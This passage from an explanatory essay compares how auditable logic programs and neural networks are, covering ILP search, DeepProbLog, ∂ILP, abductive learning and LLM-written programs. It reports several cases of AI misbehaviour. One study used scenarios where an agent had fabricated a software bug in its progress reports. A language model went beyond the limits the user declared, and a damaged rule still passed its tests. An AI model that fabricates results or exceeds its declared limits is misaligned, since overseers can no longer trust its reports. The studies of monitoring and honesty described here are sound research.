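Family relations suit logic programs because they have exact definitions, which many everyday words lack. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the example of "game". Board games, ball games and solitary card games resemble one another in various ways, but no single feature seems to define them all. Leech and colleagues suspect that most human-level concepts depend on continuous features and on similarity to known examples, and that rules may not be enough to capture them.

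A program for such a concept can become very long. Suppose something counts as a game if it has at least 6 of 12 typical features. Without helper predicates, a program needs 924 rules, one for each set of six features. If the threshold is 10 of 20 features, it needs 184,756. A single unit of a neural network can represent either concept by adding up the features and comparing the total with the threshold.

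A more expressive logic language removes this particular difficulty. Answer set programs can count, so one rule is enough:

```
game(X) :- thing(X), #count{F : typical(X,F)} >= 6.
```

This works because every feature counts equally. If competition mattered more than luck, and luck more than having a winner, the rule would need a weight for each feature. The auditor would then read much the same numbers that the network's unit contains. The features also have to mean something on their own. Lipton's test of decomposability excludes models with anonymous or highly engineered inputs, however simple their rules are.

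*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, extends the argument to whole AI systems. "Giant inscrutable matrices" is a common complaint on that forum about the blocks of numbers inside neural networks. The essay argues that an alternative probably does not exist, because evolution and engineers have reached or approached general intelligence only with large numbers of simple connected units. Digital networks are also the easiest such systems to study. Biological neurons fire at different times, and measuring the strength of even one connection can take a great deal of work.

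The essay also argues that language models are hard to interpret because of their domain. A language model has to represent anything that people write about, so any other kind of model that predicted all human text as well as GPT-4 would also be hard to interpret, whether it consisted of matrices or rules.

Rewriting the network as rules does not avoid this. A network made of ReLUs, the most common type of unit, applies a different linear formula in each region of its input space. In principle, someone could convert it into a decision tree that gives exactly the same answers, but the tree could be too large to read. Lipton's warning about unwieldy rule lists would then apply.

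The argument is strongest for general-purpose models. A system that approves loans or ranks patients does not have to represent everything people write about, and Rudin's three-rule list shows that a narrow task can have a short solution. The way networks store concepts is also a source of difficulty, in addition to the domain. Many researchers believe that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts overlap and no single number represents a single concept. A program with a separate predicate for each concept would avoid this overlap, even if it were very long.

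### How fast the search grows

Even if a short program exists, a learner has to find it. The earlier count of candidate programs for the family used at most three body predicates, but realistic background theories can contain many more. Consider single rules with a fixed head, two-place predicates and five variables, which is enough to define a great-great-grandparent. Each predicate can apply to any of 25 ordered pairs of variables, so p predicates give 25p possible conditions. The number of possible bodies with n conditions is the number of ways to choose n of them:

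| Predicates | 2 conditions | 3 conditions | 4 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 2,300 | 12,650 |
| 10 | 31,125 | 2,573,000 | 159 million |
| 100 | 3,123,750 | 2.6 billion | 1.6 trillion |

With 100 predicates, there are about 10^24 programs made of two such four-condition rules. Some rule bodies differ only in their variable names, but removing these duplicates does not change the pattern of growth.

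Neural networks avoid this enumeration because they are usually trained by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error and then adjusts all the weights together. Schmid and De Raedt's *Approaches and Applications of Inductive Programming* reports on a 2023 seminar for specialists in learning programs from examples, held at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. The participants saw their field's lack of a comparable general method as a potentially crucial problem.

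One speaker, Martin Berger, said the field was stuck and urged ILP researchers to move their work to graphics processors, the chips that made deep learning fast. He proposed aiming for at least a hundredfold speedup. In the last row of the table, however, going from three conditions to four multiplies the number of bodies by 624, so a hundredfold speedup would not offset even one more condition.

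Popper's pruning helps more, and so does reusing earlier results. With parent as the only predicate, "great-great-grandparent" requires four conditions, and there are 12,650 possible bodies of that length. If the learner has already learned grandparent, two conditions and three variables are enough:

```
great_great_grandparent(X,Y) :- grandparent(X,Z), grandparent(Z,Y).
```

These two predicates and three variables allow only 153 rule bodies with two conditions. This reduction depends on having the right intermediate concept, which must come from a person, an earlier task or predicate invention.

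### Examining a network from outside and inside

Lipton observes that human decision-makers are not transparent in any of the senses he defines, since nobody can step through the computations of a brain. People still examine one another's decisions by asking for reasons and looking at past conduct. Auditors can examine a network similarly by varying its inputs and comparing its answers, as in the asthma example. But an explanation can satisfy the listener without being correct, and Lipton considers it an open question how anyone would prove that an explanation is correct.

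Researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which they can't do with a brain. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used this access to find intermediate steps that Anthropic's Claude models take without writing them down. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model has a list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer takes as input and adds to. After the final layer, a fixed matrix converts the residual stream into a score for every possible next token.

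The researchers wanted to know which words an intermediate state disposes the model to produce. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in the residual stream h at one position t would affect its final value at the same position and at later positions t′. They then averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], where t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying an intermediate state by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. The averaging separates the model's general disposition to use a word from the effect of a single prompt.

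One prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears on the list in the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the component for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They made similar swaps on 50 factual questions with one unstated step. The answer changed as intended in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

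Exchanging the animals might have worked because the component for "spider" already contained the answer 8. To check, Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers directly. Exchanging the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs. The proof that Jake is Harry's grandparent has a similar intermediate step, because it depends on John's relationship to both of them.

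The same study gives some evidence that engineers can change a network in a way they can inspect. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections based on ethical principles when interrupted in the middle of a task. They then placed it in 27 situations where an agent had failed to find a software bug and had fabricated one, and asked only for a progress report, not a reflection. The average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the fabrication as real. When they suppressed the components for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22, so those components accounted for most of the improvement. On a second test of deception, suppressing such components reversed only part of the gain.

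This method does not provide enough for an audit. Even on the larger models, 30% of the exchanges failed. The method can directly identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and some of its word lists make no sense to a reader. The lists also leave out the relations between words. A list containing "Jake", "Harry" and "grandparent" would not show who is whose grandparent, whereas grandparent(jake,harry) does.

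Some behaviour also bypasses the representations that the method reads. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the component for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. A harmful habit might escape detection in the same way if training had reinforced it strongly enough. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recommend the method as one auditing tool among several and do not claim that it is sufficient for monitoring a model. *J-Space*, an explanation of the work on the Hugging Face website, reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can try the method.

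Each of these experiments covers only particular prompts. The resolution proof about mothers' mothers covered every possible family, and nothing in this work gives a comparable guarantee about a network.

### A network that writes the program

A developer can use a neural network for learning and still deploy a readable program by having a language model write it. This also addresses the search problem, because the model proposes likely programs without listing every candidate. Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026), in *ALBI*, built such a system by replacing Popper's candidate generator with a language model.

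ALBI prompts the language model to write three candidate programs, using the background theory, the examples and a list of allowed predicates. It then runs each candidate on the examples in Prolog, a standard logic programming language. If none fits, ALBI classifies the best one as too general, too specific or invalid Prolog. The next prompt includes the failed program and examples of its mistakes, and the process repeats for up to 20 rounds. ALBI keeps any rule that covers some positive examples and no negative ones, then prompts only for rules that cover the remaining positives.

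ALBI ranks candidates that cover no negatives by giving each one 100 points plus the percentage of positives it covers. Any other candidate receives F1/(1 + FP), where FP is the number of negatives it covers. F1 combines precision, the share of covered examples that are positive, with recall, the share of positives that the candidate covers. In the family example, the rule that makes every parent a grandparent of everyone covers both positives and both negatives. It has a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2/3, so its score is 0.22.

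The correct grandparent rule scores 200, but so does the rule that covers only paternal grandparents. A language model might still propose the correct rule because it can use the meaning of the word "grandparent", which Popper cannot.

To find out how much the models relied on such knowledge, Benterki and colleagues ran every task twice, once with the original predicate names and once with meaningless ones such as p1. They used 30 tasks from Popper's own test suite, including list processing, game rules and spatial puzzles. Popper and all three language models solved every task:

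| Generator | Mean rounds, original names | Mean rounds, meaningless names | Mean seconds, original names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | 6.8 | not run | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.7 | 2.6 | 333.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 397.7 |
| GPT 5.4 Pro | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1,631.9 |

The predicate names helped the language models, but the models could manage without them. The models needed fewer rounds than Popper but much more time. However, on one task that took Popper nearly 20 minutes, they finished within two rounds. The models may also have seen tasks from Popper's suite during training, and changing the predicate names would not completely disguise a familiar task.

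In this experiment, "solved" means that the program fits the examples supplied, which is a weak test when there are no negative examples. One task without negative examples was to learn rules for what the pointers in a computer program can refer to. Gemini wrote the four textbook rules in one round, while Popper returned a program that relied on coincidences in the data and would fail on larger inputs. GPT 5.4 Pro damaged a correct rule while trying to shorten it, and the damaged version still passed.

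Replacing Popper's generator with a language model also gives up some of the control that made ILP attractive. Popper searches its whole space, so it can establish that no program within the language bias, the limits set by the user, fits the examples. A language model's failure to find a program doesn't establish that none exists. GPT 5.4 Pro also went beyond the language bias in nine of the ten list-processing and similar programming tasks by using a list notation that the user had not declared, and ALBI accepted the result.

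### Programs that pass their tests and still lose

Language models can write programs in ordinary programming languages too. Google DeepMind's *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) describes a system in which a language model turns a game's written rules and some sample play into Python code. The code lists the legal moves, calculates their effects and determines when the game ends. A conventional search algorithm then uses the code to look ahead and choose a move. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for AI agents, notes that with this approach the same code always gives the same result and people can verify it, but each environment needs its own program.

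Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, reproduced the approach with models from the GPT-5.4 family. In Connect Four, the written code combined with search won 29 games to 1 against the same language model choosing moves directly. Developers usually accept such code once it correctly predicts every move in a sample of random games. Aguilar Martín asked whether code that passes this test is good enough to use in play.

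He added a tiebreak rule to a small board game: if the game reaches its move limit, the player with more material wins. The rule decides only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. When the sample contained no such ending, code without the rule passed the test perfectly. To measure the effect of omitting the rule, he built an equivalent player by hand and had it play 4,800 games against an opponent with the full rules. It won 40.4%, counting draws as half a win, while a player with the full rules won 49.5% against the same kind of opponent.

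If a rule comes into play in a fraction r of random games, a test of N independent games misses it with probability (1 − r)^N. The expected harm is this probability multiplied by the loss the omission causes in play. A ten-game test misses the tiebreak rule 78% of the time, and a tester needs 119 games for a 95% chance of seeing it. For a rule that affects one random game in a thousand, the same chance requires 2,995 games.

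Adding examples did not fix the code. The language models translated the rules they were given but did not infer the missing one, even from examples chosen to show it. This seems to conflict with the ALBI results, where language models inferred rules successfully. The likely explanation is that ALBI's tasks supply the relevant predicates and contain only examples of the target, whereas in the board game the models had a written description that looked complete and many moves that fitted it. Aguilar Martín's study has a single author and uses a rule chosen to be rare and decisive, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

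Choosing the tests differently can help more than adding random ones. In another game, Beacon, players must work out a hidden state from what they observe. Aguilar Martín wrote a faulty function for this step by hand. It made no errors in 8,156 checks drawn from random games, yet the player that used it lost every game. When he replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game by a competent player, the function made four errors and failed the test.

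### What an audit of the code covers

Most of the audit of a finished program is the same whether a language model or Popper wrote it. The auditor can trace a decision, look for a counterexample to a requirement and delete a faulty clause. The guarantees are weaker for Python than for Datalog, because no general procedure can decide what an arbitrary Python program will do. The network that wrote the code does not need to be interpretable for any of this, as long as it plays no part in the decisions.

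An auditor who reads the code sees only what it contains, so they need an independent account of what should be there to notice a missing rule. An auditor with the official rules of the board game could compare them with the code and see that the tiebreak was missing. If the auditor had only the incomplete description given to the language model, the code would look correct. An auditor of an ILP program needs a record of the examples and the language bias. When a language model writes the program, that record must therefore also include the prompts, the model's version and the candidates that failed.

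An approval also applies only to the version the auditor examined. If the developers later ask the language model for an update, it may write a different program from the same prompt, and the new program needs its own audit.

The games and the ALBI tasks all begin with symbols, such as the position of a piece or a fact about a list. A system that starts from a photograph or a medical scan must first convert it into symbols. If a neural network does this, every decision depends on it, and an auditor who reads only the symbolic program will not see the network's mistakes.

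## The case for combining a neural front end with logical rules

In a combined system, a neural front end turns an image or a scan into symbols, such as "this digit is a 1", and a readable logic program works out the decision from them. Supporters of this design accept that nobody can fully read the network, but argue that an auditor can examine how the system gets from symbols to a decision and can test the network by comparing its symbols with the images.

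The simplest way to build such a system is to train the network on labelled images, freeze it, and then write or learn the rules. Labelling every object in every image is expensive, so researchers have developed methods that train the network from final answers alone and use the rules to infer which symbols it should have produced.

### Adding up the proofs

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, extended a probabilistic logic language with neural predicates, which are predicates whose probabilities come from a network. Their main example adds two handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. A person writes the rule for addition:

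```
addition(X,Y,Z) :- digit(X,A), digit(Y,B), Z is A+B.
```

For each of two images, the network supplies a probability for every digit the image might show. To answer a query about the sum of the two digits, DeepProbLog finds all the combinations of digits that would prove it and adds up the probabilities of those combinations.

Suppose the digits can only be 0 or 1. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.9 of being a 1, and the second a probability of 0.2:

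| First digit | Second digit | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |

Two combinations prove that the sum is 1, so its probability is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74.

Training needs only the correct sum as a label, not labels for the individual digits. If the label for this pair is 1, raising the first probability from 0.90 to 0.91 would raise the total probability of that sum by 0.006, and raising the second from 0.20 to 0.21 would lower it by 0.008. Gradient descent therefore adjusts the network's weights to raise the first probability and lower the second.

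However, a sum of 1 is not enough to determine which digit is which. A network that read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 would also give this sum a probability of 0.74. Pairs that add up to 0 or 2 would expose the mistake. If the training data contained no such pairs, the mistake would be a reasoning shortcut, a wrong grounding that still yields correct final answers in training.

Adding the probabilities of two proofs counts some cases twice if both proofs can hold at once. In another example from Manhaeve and colleagues, an alarm goes off if there is a burglary, with a probability of 0.1, or an earthquake, with a probability of 0.2. Adding the two gives 0.3, but this counts a burglary during an earthquake twice. DeepProbLog instead adds the probabilities of the separate situations (burglary only, earthquake only, and both), which gives 0.28.

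The multiplication also assumes that the network's errors on the two images are independent. They may not be if the same person wrote both digits in an unusual hand. Without this assumption, the true probability that the sum is 1 could be anywhere between 0.70 and 0.90, given the same two probabilities. An auditor who relies on the figure of 0.74 is therefore trusting the independence assumption as well as the network.

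On real MNIST digits, DeepProbLog learned faster and reached a higher F1 score than a network that classified each pair of images directly into one of the 19 possible sums. After a small change to the program, DeepProbLog could also add three-digit numbers, although it had trained only on single digits. Accuracy fell somewhat because there were more digits to misread. In a separate test based on a game with a coin and coloured balls, the networks learned to recognise the coin's sides and the balls' colours from 256 examples labelled only with the game's outcome.

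People wrote the rules in these experiments. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), an extended version of the paper, lists inductive programming among the language's uses, but in the 2018 experiments this meant filling gaps in a human-written program. One program sorted a list by repeatedly comparing neighbouring numbers, and a network filled the gap by deciding whether to swap them. After training on much shorter lists, the program sorted lists of 64 numbers without error. However, an auditor could read every line of it without learning how it decides which number comes first, because the network makes that decision.

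### Learning the rules by gradient descent

Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, used gradient descent to learn the rules themselves. Their system, ∂ILP, works as follows:

1. The user supplies a template that limits the number of variables and invented predicates. Each learned predicate has up to two rules, and each rule has up to two different conditions.
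2. The system generates every rule that fits the template. It gives each possible pair of rules a weight and converts the weights into probabilities that add up to one.
3. It applies the rules to the background facts for a fixed number of steps. Statements have values between 0 and 1, and the value of "A and B" is the value of A times the value of B. The system averages the results of all the rule pairs according to their probabilities.
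4. It compares the result with the label and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Evans and Grefenstette repeated this for 6,000 training steps.

To extract a program afterwards, they kept every rule with a probability above 0.1, a threshold they called arbitrary. This rounding can change the system's conclusions.

In the family example, suppose single rules compete instead of pairs, and training gives the correct grandparent rule a probability of 0.6 and the father's-side rule 0.4. Both rules make Jake a grandparent of Harry, so after one step of inference that statement has a value of 1. Only the correct rule makes him a grandparent of Ted, so that statement has a value of 0.6. The printed program contains both rules, so both statements are true in it. A conclusion that depends on two statements like the one about Ted has a value of 0.36 in the trained system. With a cut-off of one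 half, the trained system would reject this conclusion, although the printed program accepts it.

Rounding can also remove a rule. If the father's-side rule had a probability of 0.92 and the correct rule 0.08, the printed program would contain only the father's-side rule. It would no longer derive that Ted is Jake's grandchild, and nothing in it would show that the trained system had given that conclusion any weight.

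On tasks without labelling errors, Evans and Grefenstette found that training put all the probability on one solution unless it got stuck, so rounding the weights to produce a printed program lost nothing. The rules became less clear-cut as they added errors to the labels. Developers can avoid a discrepancy between the weighted program and the printed one by testing and deploying the printed one.

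Training ∂ILP often gets stuck. Across 200 random starts, it learned a correct grandparent program 96.5% of the time and a correct uncle program 70% of the time. For "Fizz", the property of being divisible by three, it succeeded in only 10% of runs. Evans and Grefenstette recommend running the system many times and keeping the result with the lowest training error. The system also needs so much memory that they limited it to predicates with at most two arguments and to small sets of examples.

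In 2017, the main attraction of learning rules by gradient descent was that it tolerated wrong labels. Evans and Grefenstette mislabeled a share of the positive and negative examples in six tasks. With 10% of the labels wrong, the mean squared error on new data was zero to three decimal places in four tasks, 0.005 in a fifth and 0.065 in the sixth. With 20% wrong, it ranged from 0.005 to 0.171. They compared this with traditional ILP, which fails if it has to fit even one wrong label. Symbolic learners such as FastLAS2 can also tolerate wrong labels, so noise alone is no longer a strong reason to choose gradient descent.

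Multiplying values also makes "and" stricter than a reader might expect. If two conditions each have a value of 0.7, their product is 0.49, so two fairly likely conditions yield a conclusion below one half. Sen, de Carvalho and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks*, address this by learning the meaning of "and" together with the rules. For inputs x and y, their version of "and" is

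β − w₁(1 − x) − w₂(1 − y),

with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. Training adjusts β and the two weights, but only within limits that keep the formula close to ordinary logic. The user chooses a threshold, such as 0.7. If both inputs are at least 0.7, the output must be at least 0.7, and if either input is at most 0.3, the output must be at most 0.3. Setting both weights to 4 and β to 3.1 satisfies these limits. Two inputs of 0.7 then give 0.7, while inputs of 1 and 0.3 give 0.3.

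An auditor can therefore read such a unit as "and" whenever its inputs are clearly high or clearly low. For inputs between 0.3 and 0.7, its behaviour depends on the learned numbers. Sen and colleagues report that, at predicting missing facts in databases, their rules improved on the best earlier rule-based results by a relative 4 to 16%. These tasks start from symbols, so they do not test recognition.

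### Correcting the network's symbols

Abduction means inferring facts that would explain an observation. In abductive learning, a logic program uses abduction to correct a neural network's output, and the network trains on the corrections. *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to images of handwritten binary equations, labelled only as correct or incorrect. The system started with rules for how an equation is laid out and how to calculate digit by digit, but it had to learn to recognise the characters and what operation the plus sign stood for.

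The network starts with random weights, so its first symbols are mostly wrong. The program checks whether they are consistent with the labels and the background theory. If they are not, a search procedure picks positions that may be wrong, and the program looks for symbols there that would make the equations consistent. The network then trains on the revised symbols as if they were correct, and the cycle repeats.

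*Adaptive Data-Knowledge Alignment in Genetic Perturbation Prediction* (2025) applies the same cycle to predicting what happens when a gene is altered. The system first trains a network on labelled data. When the network's predictions on unlabelled data conflict with a knowledge base, the system revises those predictions and retrains the network.

The corrections can be wrong because several sets of symbols may explain the same answer. Suppose two binary digits add up to 1 but the network has labelled both as 1. Changing either label to 0 would fix the sum. A sum of 500 from two numbers of up to three digits has 501 possible explanations. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) warns that choosing the wrong explanation gives the network false labels, which later rounds can reinforce. It proposes controlling the number of possible explanations as well as choosing among them more carefully.

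Gao and Jiang (2026), in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, worked out when such a mistake becomes permanent. They studied a simplified system that uses two-valued labels and a fixed numerical description of each image, and that weighs all possible explanations by their probability instead of choosing one. If the label sets that the rules allow all differ from one another in at least two labels, and their probabilities add up to more than one half, further training with small enough steps cannot change the labels that the network currently favours.

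The two binary digits from the DeepProbLog example meet this condition. If the label is 1, the rules allow "1 then 0" and "0 then 1", which differ in both positions and have a total probability of 0.74. Training on this pair alone would lead the network to read it as "1 then 0". If the true digits were "0 then 1", the system would keep giving the right sum while misreading both digits.

Gao and Jiang also prove that training can settle on wrong labels even when only the correct explanation satisfies all the rules. In their image experiments, two standard versions of gradient descent produced different explanations of the same data. An auditor would therefore need to know how the developers trained the network as well as which rules they used.

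### Learning rules and recognition together

*Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà and colleagues, 2026) presents γILP, a system that learns rules from images without labels for the objects in them. A network already trained on other data turns each image into a list of numbers. A second component sorts these lists into groups, and a third learns rules about the groups. The second and third components train together, so errors in the rules can change the grouping.

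For tasks with MNIST digits, the researchers gave γILP relations between images, such as which image shows the successor of another, and set the number of groups to ten, one for each digit. They kept only rules that produced no false positives, and these rules covered every true case of "predecessor", "odd", "even" and "less than". γILP did not learn complete rules for "Fizz" and "Buzz" (divisibility by five), which needed at least four and six variables, respectively, and were too long to learn within the time limit.

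A second set of tasks used Kandinsky patterns, which are pictures of simple coloured shapes. Here the system had no predefined relations. It had to classify pictures as positive if they contained a red object, a triangle, or two separate pairs of objects with matching shapes, where one pair shared a colour and the other did not. For each pattern, the researchers used 30 pictures for training and 30 for testing, and reported the best of ten runs:

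| Pattern | γILP | Image network alone | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs | 75% | 63% | 46% | 67% |
| One red object | 100% | 80% | 100% | 38% |
| One triangle | 100% | 90% | 100% | 78% |

Reporting the best run overstates typical performance. Random guessing would be right half the time on average, but the best of ten runs on 30 pictures would reach about 64%. The two perfect scores are far above 64%, while the result for two pairs is closer to it. The two language models date from 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence about newer ones.

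The learned rules for these patterns contain predicates without meaningful names. To name them, the researchers showed a language model examples of the objects each predicate covered and asked what those objects had in common. They then merged the named predicates into a more general rule. This produced a correct rule for the red-object pattern. The final rule for the two-pair pattern accepts any picture in which two objects have the same shape and different colours. It leaves out the second pair, so it wrongly accepts some negative pictures. An auditor would need the original definition to notice the gap, as with the missing tiebreak rule in the board game.

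### What an auditor can check

Suppose a network reads owners' names from scanned company filings, and a logic program enforces the earlier ban on loans between companies with the same owner.

The auditor can trace a blocked loan through the program to two facts about ownership. The trace ends there because the network gives a probability for each fact but no proof. If the system stores the scans with the facts, the auditor can at least check whether a person would read the same names. The same check helps locate the fault when the program approves a forbidden loan. If one of the names was wrong, the fault is in the network, although finding its cause there is much harder. If both names were right, the fault is in the rules or in other facts they used.

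Predicting what the system will do with a new filing requires an estimate of how often the network errs. The frozen network that Evans and Grefenstette used in their image experiments was right on 98% of test digits. If its errors are independent, it would read both digits of a pair correctly about 96% of the time, and all six digits of two three-digit numbers about 89% of the time. Improving the rule for addition would not change these figures. They also apply only to images like those in the test, so a new type of filing would require a new estimate.

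An auditor can confirm that the program never approves a loan between companies with the same recorded owner, but the companies may still share an owner if the network misread a name. If the network reads 98% of names correctly and its errors are independent, about 4% of decisions will use at least one wrong name. Some of these errors will block a permitted loan, and others may allow a forbidden one.

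Correcting a rule is as easy as in any other logic program, provided the meanings of the network's symbols match their names. If the network learned its symbols through the old rule, they may work only with that rule. DeepProbLog's digit network remained useful when the program changed from single digits to longer numbers, which is encouraging, but developers should test whether the symbols still work each time they edit a rule. They can correct a single misread name in a filing by hand. Preventing similar errors usually requires retraining the network, which can change how it reads other filings.

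The combination therefore meets all five of the auditor's needs for the steps that follow recognition. For recognition itself, the auditor can check individual symbols against the images and measure error rates, but cannot trace how the network produced a symbol or prove that it will produce the right one.

### Whether combined systems lose the advantages of ILP

Leech and colleagues find combining neural and symbolic methods attractive, but they object that current attempts tend to lose the safety properties that make ILP appealing. Several of the systems described here support this objection. ∂ILP reduces an error score instead of requiring its rules to fit every example, and its results depend on random starting weights. Dai and colleagues' system passes the results of its logical reasoning to another neural network, which produces the final answer, so an auditor could verify every rule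 and still not know how the system decides.

Other systems may have no rules to read. Neural Logic Machines use small networks in place of "and", "or" and "not". Sen and colleagues point out that no standard method exists for translating such networks back into logic. *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* acknowledges that people cannot explicitly extract the rules these machines learn, but still builds on the machines, partly because they use less memory than ∂ILP when there are many objects.

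The objection is weaker against a system in which fixed, ordinary rules make the final decision. In DeepProbLog, the logic uses the network's output probabilities but not its internal weights, so an auditor can check the rules separately. The earlier proof that a program recognises every mother's mother as a grandparent would still hold if a network supplied the facts about mothers. The rules can also enforce a prohibition whatever the network outputs, because DeepProbLog gives a forbidden result a probability of zero if no combination of symbols allows it. For example, its addition program can never return a sum above 18 for two single digits.

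This guarantee still holds if someone gives the program two photographs of cats, but the program will return a sum anyway. The network has to divide its probability among the ten digits, and the addition rule has no output for an image that contains no digit. A developer could add a category for unrecognised images, but the program would then depend on the network to assign images to that category correctly.

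Checking the rules separately also works only if the deployed program is the one the auditor read. This condition fails if the system keeps ∂ILP's weighted rules or passes the program's result through another network.

Developers can preserve most of ILP's advantages by training the front end on labelled symbols, freezing it, and then learning the rules. Evans and Grefenstette did this in their first image experiments, using a network already trained to classify digits. They later trained the step between the network and the rules as well. In one task, that step learned to treat each digit n as 9 − n, but the learned rules offset the change, so the final answers were still correct. Labelling the symbols in advance takes more work, but it lets an auditor test the network against the labels before any rule depends on it.

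## Whether a learned program can interpret images

In a combined system, an auditor can trace a decision back only to the symbols the network outputs. If a learned program also interpreted the image, the trace could continue to the pixels. *Meta-Interpretive Learning from noisy images* (Muggleton, Dai and colleagues, 2018) describes a system called Logical Vision that attempts this. It first turns an image into facts about points, edges and shapes, then learns a program from those facts and a few labelled examples.

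### Turning pixels into shapes

The first stage is visual abduction. The observations to explain are edge points, where the image changes sharply between dark and light, and the explanation is a shape whose outline passes through them.

The system samples lines across the image and records the edge points on them. It fits a circle or an ellipse to these points, then tests the shape by looking for new edge points halfway between neighbouring ones. If the image has edges where the shape predicts them, the system keeps the shape. Otherwise it revises the shape and tests it again.

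Three points are enough to define a circle. Suppose the system finds edge points at (0,0), (8,0) and (4,8). The only circle through all three has its centre at (4,3) and a radius of 5. Its outline also passes through (4,−2), midway along the arc between the first two points. If the image has an edge there, the circle passes this test. If the edge is at (4,0) instead, the object probably has a flat side and the circle is wrong. A circle that passes every test becomes a fact:

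```
circle([4,3],5).
```

The user supplies the definitions of circles and ellipses, so the system does not discover these shapes itself. To find edge points in a clean black-and-white drawing, it only has to look for pixels with high contrast. Photographs contain noise, so for the moon and microscope images the researchers added a statistical model. The model counts how many pixels in a 10 by 10 region have each shade of grey and uses the counts to predict whether the region contains an edge point. They trained it on five images in which boxes marked the objects.

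### Filling in rule templates

The second stage is meta-interpretive learning, the method behind Metagol. The user supplies metarules (rule templates). The learner tries to prove an example, and when it lacks a rule it needs, it looks for names that fill in a template and complete the proof.

The grandparent rule has this template:

```
P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B).
```

To prove grandparent(jake,harry), the learner matches the example with the head of the template, so P is grandparent, A is Jake and B is Harry. It then has to prove Q(jake,C) and R(C,harry). If parent is the only predicate available, both Q and R must be parent, and the proof succeeds with John as C. Substituting these predicates for P, Q and R in the template gives the correct grandparent rule from one positive example.

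The example is sufficient only because so few rules were possible. If father were also available, the same example would support "father of a father" equally well. Templates reduce the search considerably. Ten predicates can fill this one in only 100 ways, while the earlier count for two conditions and five variables gave 31,125 rule bodies. Logical Vision uses nine templates, some for facts and some for rules.

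The original Metagol cannot tolerate wrong labels, so Muggleton and colleagues built a version that learns from a small random sample, tests the program on the remaining examples, and repeats this with new samples. It returns the program with the best test score. If 10% of labels are wrong, a random sample of three examples has about a 73% chance of containing no wrong labels, compared with less than 2% for a sample of 40.

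### Polygons from 40 drawings

The first experiment used computer-generated black-and-white images, each containing one polygon. The system had to learn concepts such as "triangle", "regular polygon" and "right-angled triangle" from 40 training images. The researchers compared it with support vector machines, which are statistical classifiers that separate classes by drawing a boundary between lists of numbers. Some of these lists came from hand-designed measurements of texture and edge direction, and others from a neural network published in 2015. The table gives average accuracy over five tests:

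| Concept | Best hand-designed features | Network features | Combined features | Logical Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 87% | 91% | 82% | 100% |
| Pentagon | 73% | 75% | 76% | 100% |
| Hexagon | 75% | 84% | 76% | 99% |
| Regular polygon | 71% | 59% | 64% | 100% |
| Right-angled triangle | 77% | 85% | 80% | 100% |

Some of the baselines probably learned very little. The classifier with network features scored 75% on pentagons, with almost no variation between tests. A classifier that never answered "pentagon" would do the same if triangles, quadrilaterals, pentagons and hexagons were equally common.

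This experiment uses no statistical model between the pixels and the program, so an auditor could in principle trace a classification from the rule to the edges and then to individual pixels. However, the task is especially favourable to a logic program because the drawings had no noise, shading or overlapping objects, and every concept has an exact definition in terms of sides and angles.

### The direction of the light

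The second experiment used real images, one set of the moon and one of protists (mostly single-celled organisms) under a microscope. The task was to tell whether the light came from the north, east, south or west of the picture. Each set had 360 images, 30 for each of 12 light directions, spaced like the hours on a clock face. The researchers created the different angles by rotating pictures, so each set probably shows far fewer than 360 separate scenes.

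The experiment tested whether Logical Vision, after seeing only one image, could match a classifier trained on 30. Each of the five repetitions used 128 randomly chosen images for training and 232 for testing. Support vector machines were trained on between 1 and 128 images for comparison.

By this standard it succeeded. On the moon images, the support vector machines overtook Logical Vision only after about 100 examples. On the microscope images, only one of the six had overtaken it after 30. The paper plots these accuracies without listing them. With its rules joined into one and readable names added, the program that Logical Vision learned amounts to this:

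```
highlight_direction(Object,Spot,Dir) :-
    highlight(Object,Spot), convex(Object),
    light_source(Lamp), light_source_angle(Object,Lamp,Dir).
```

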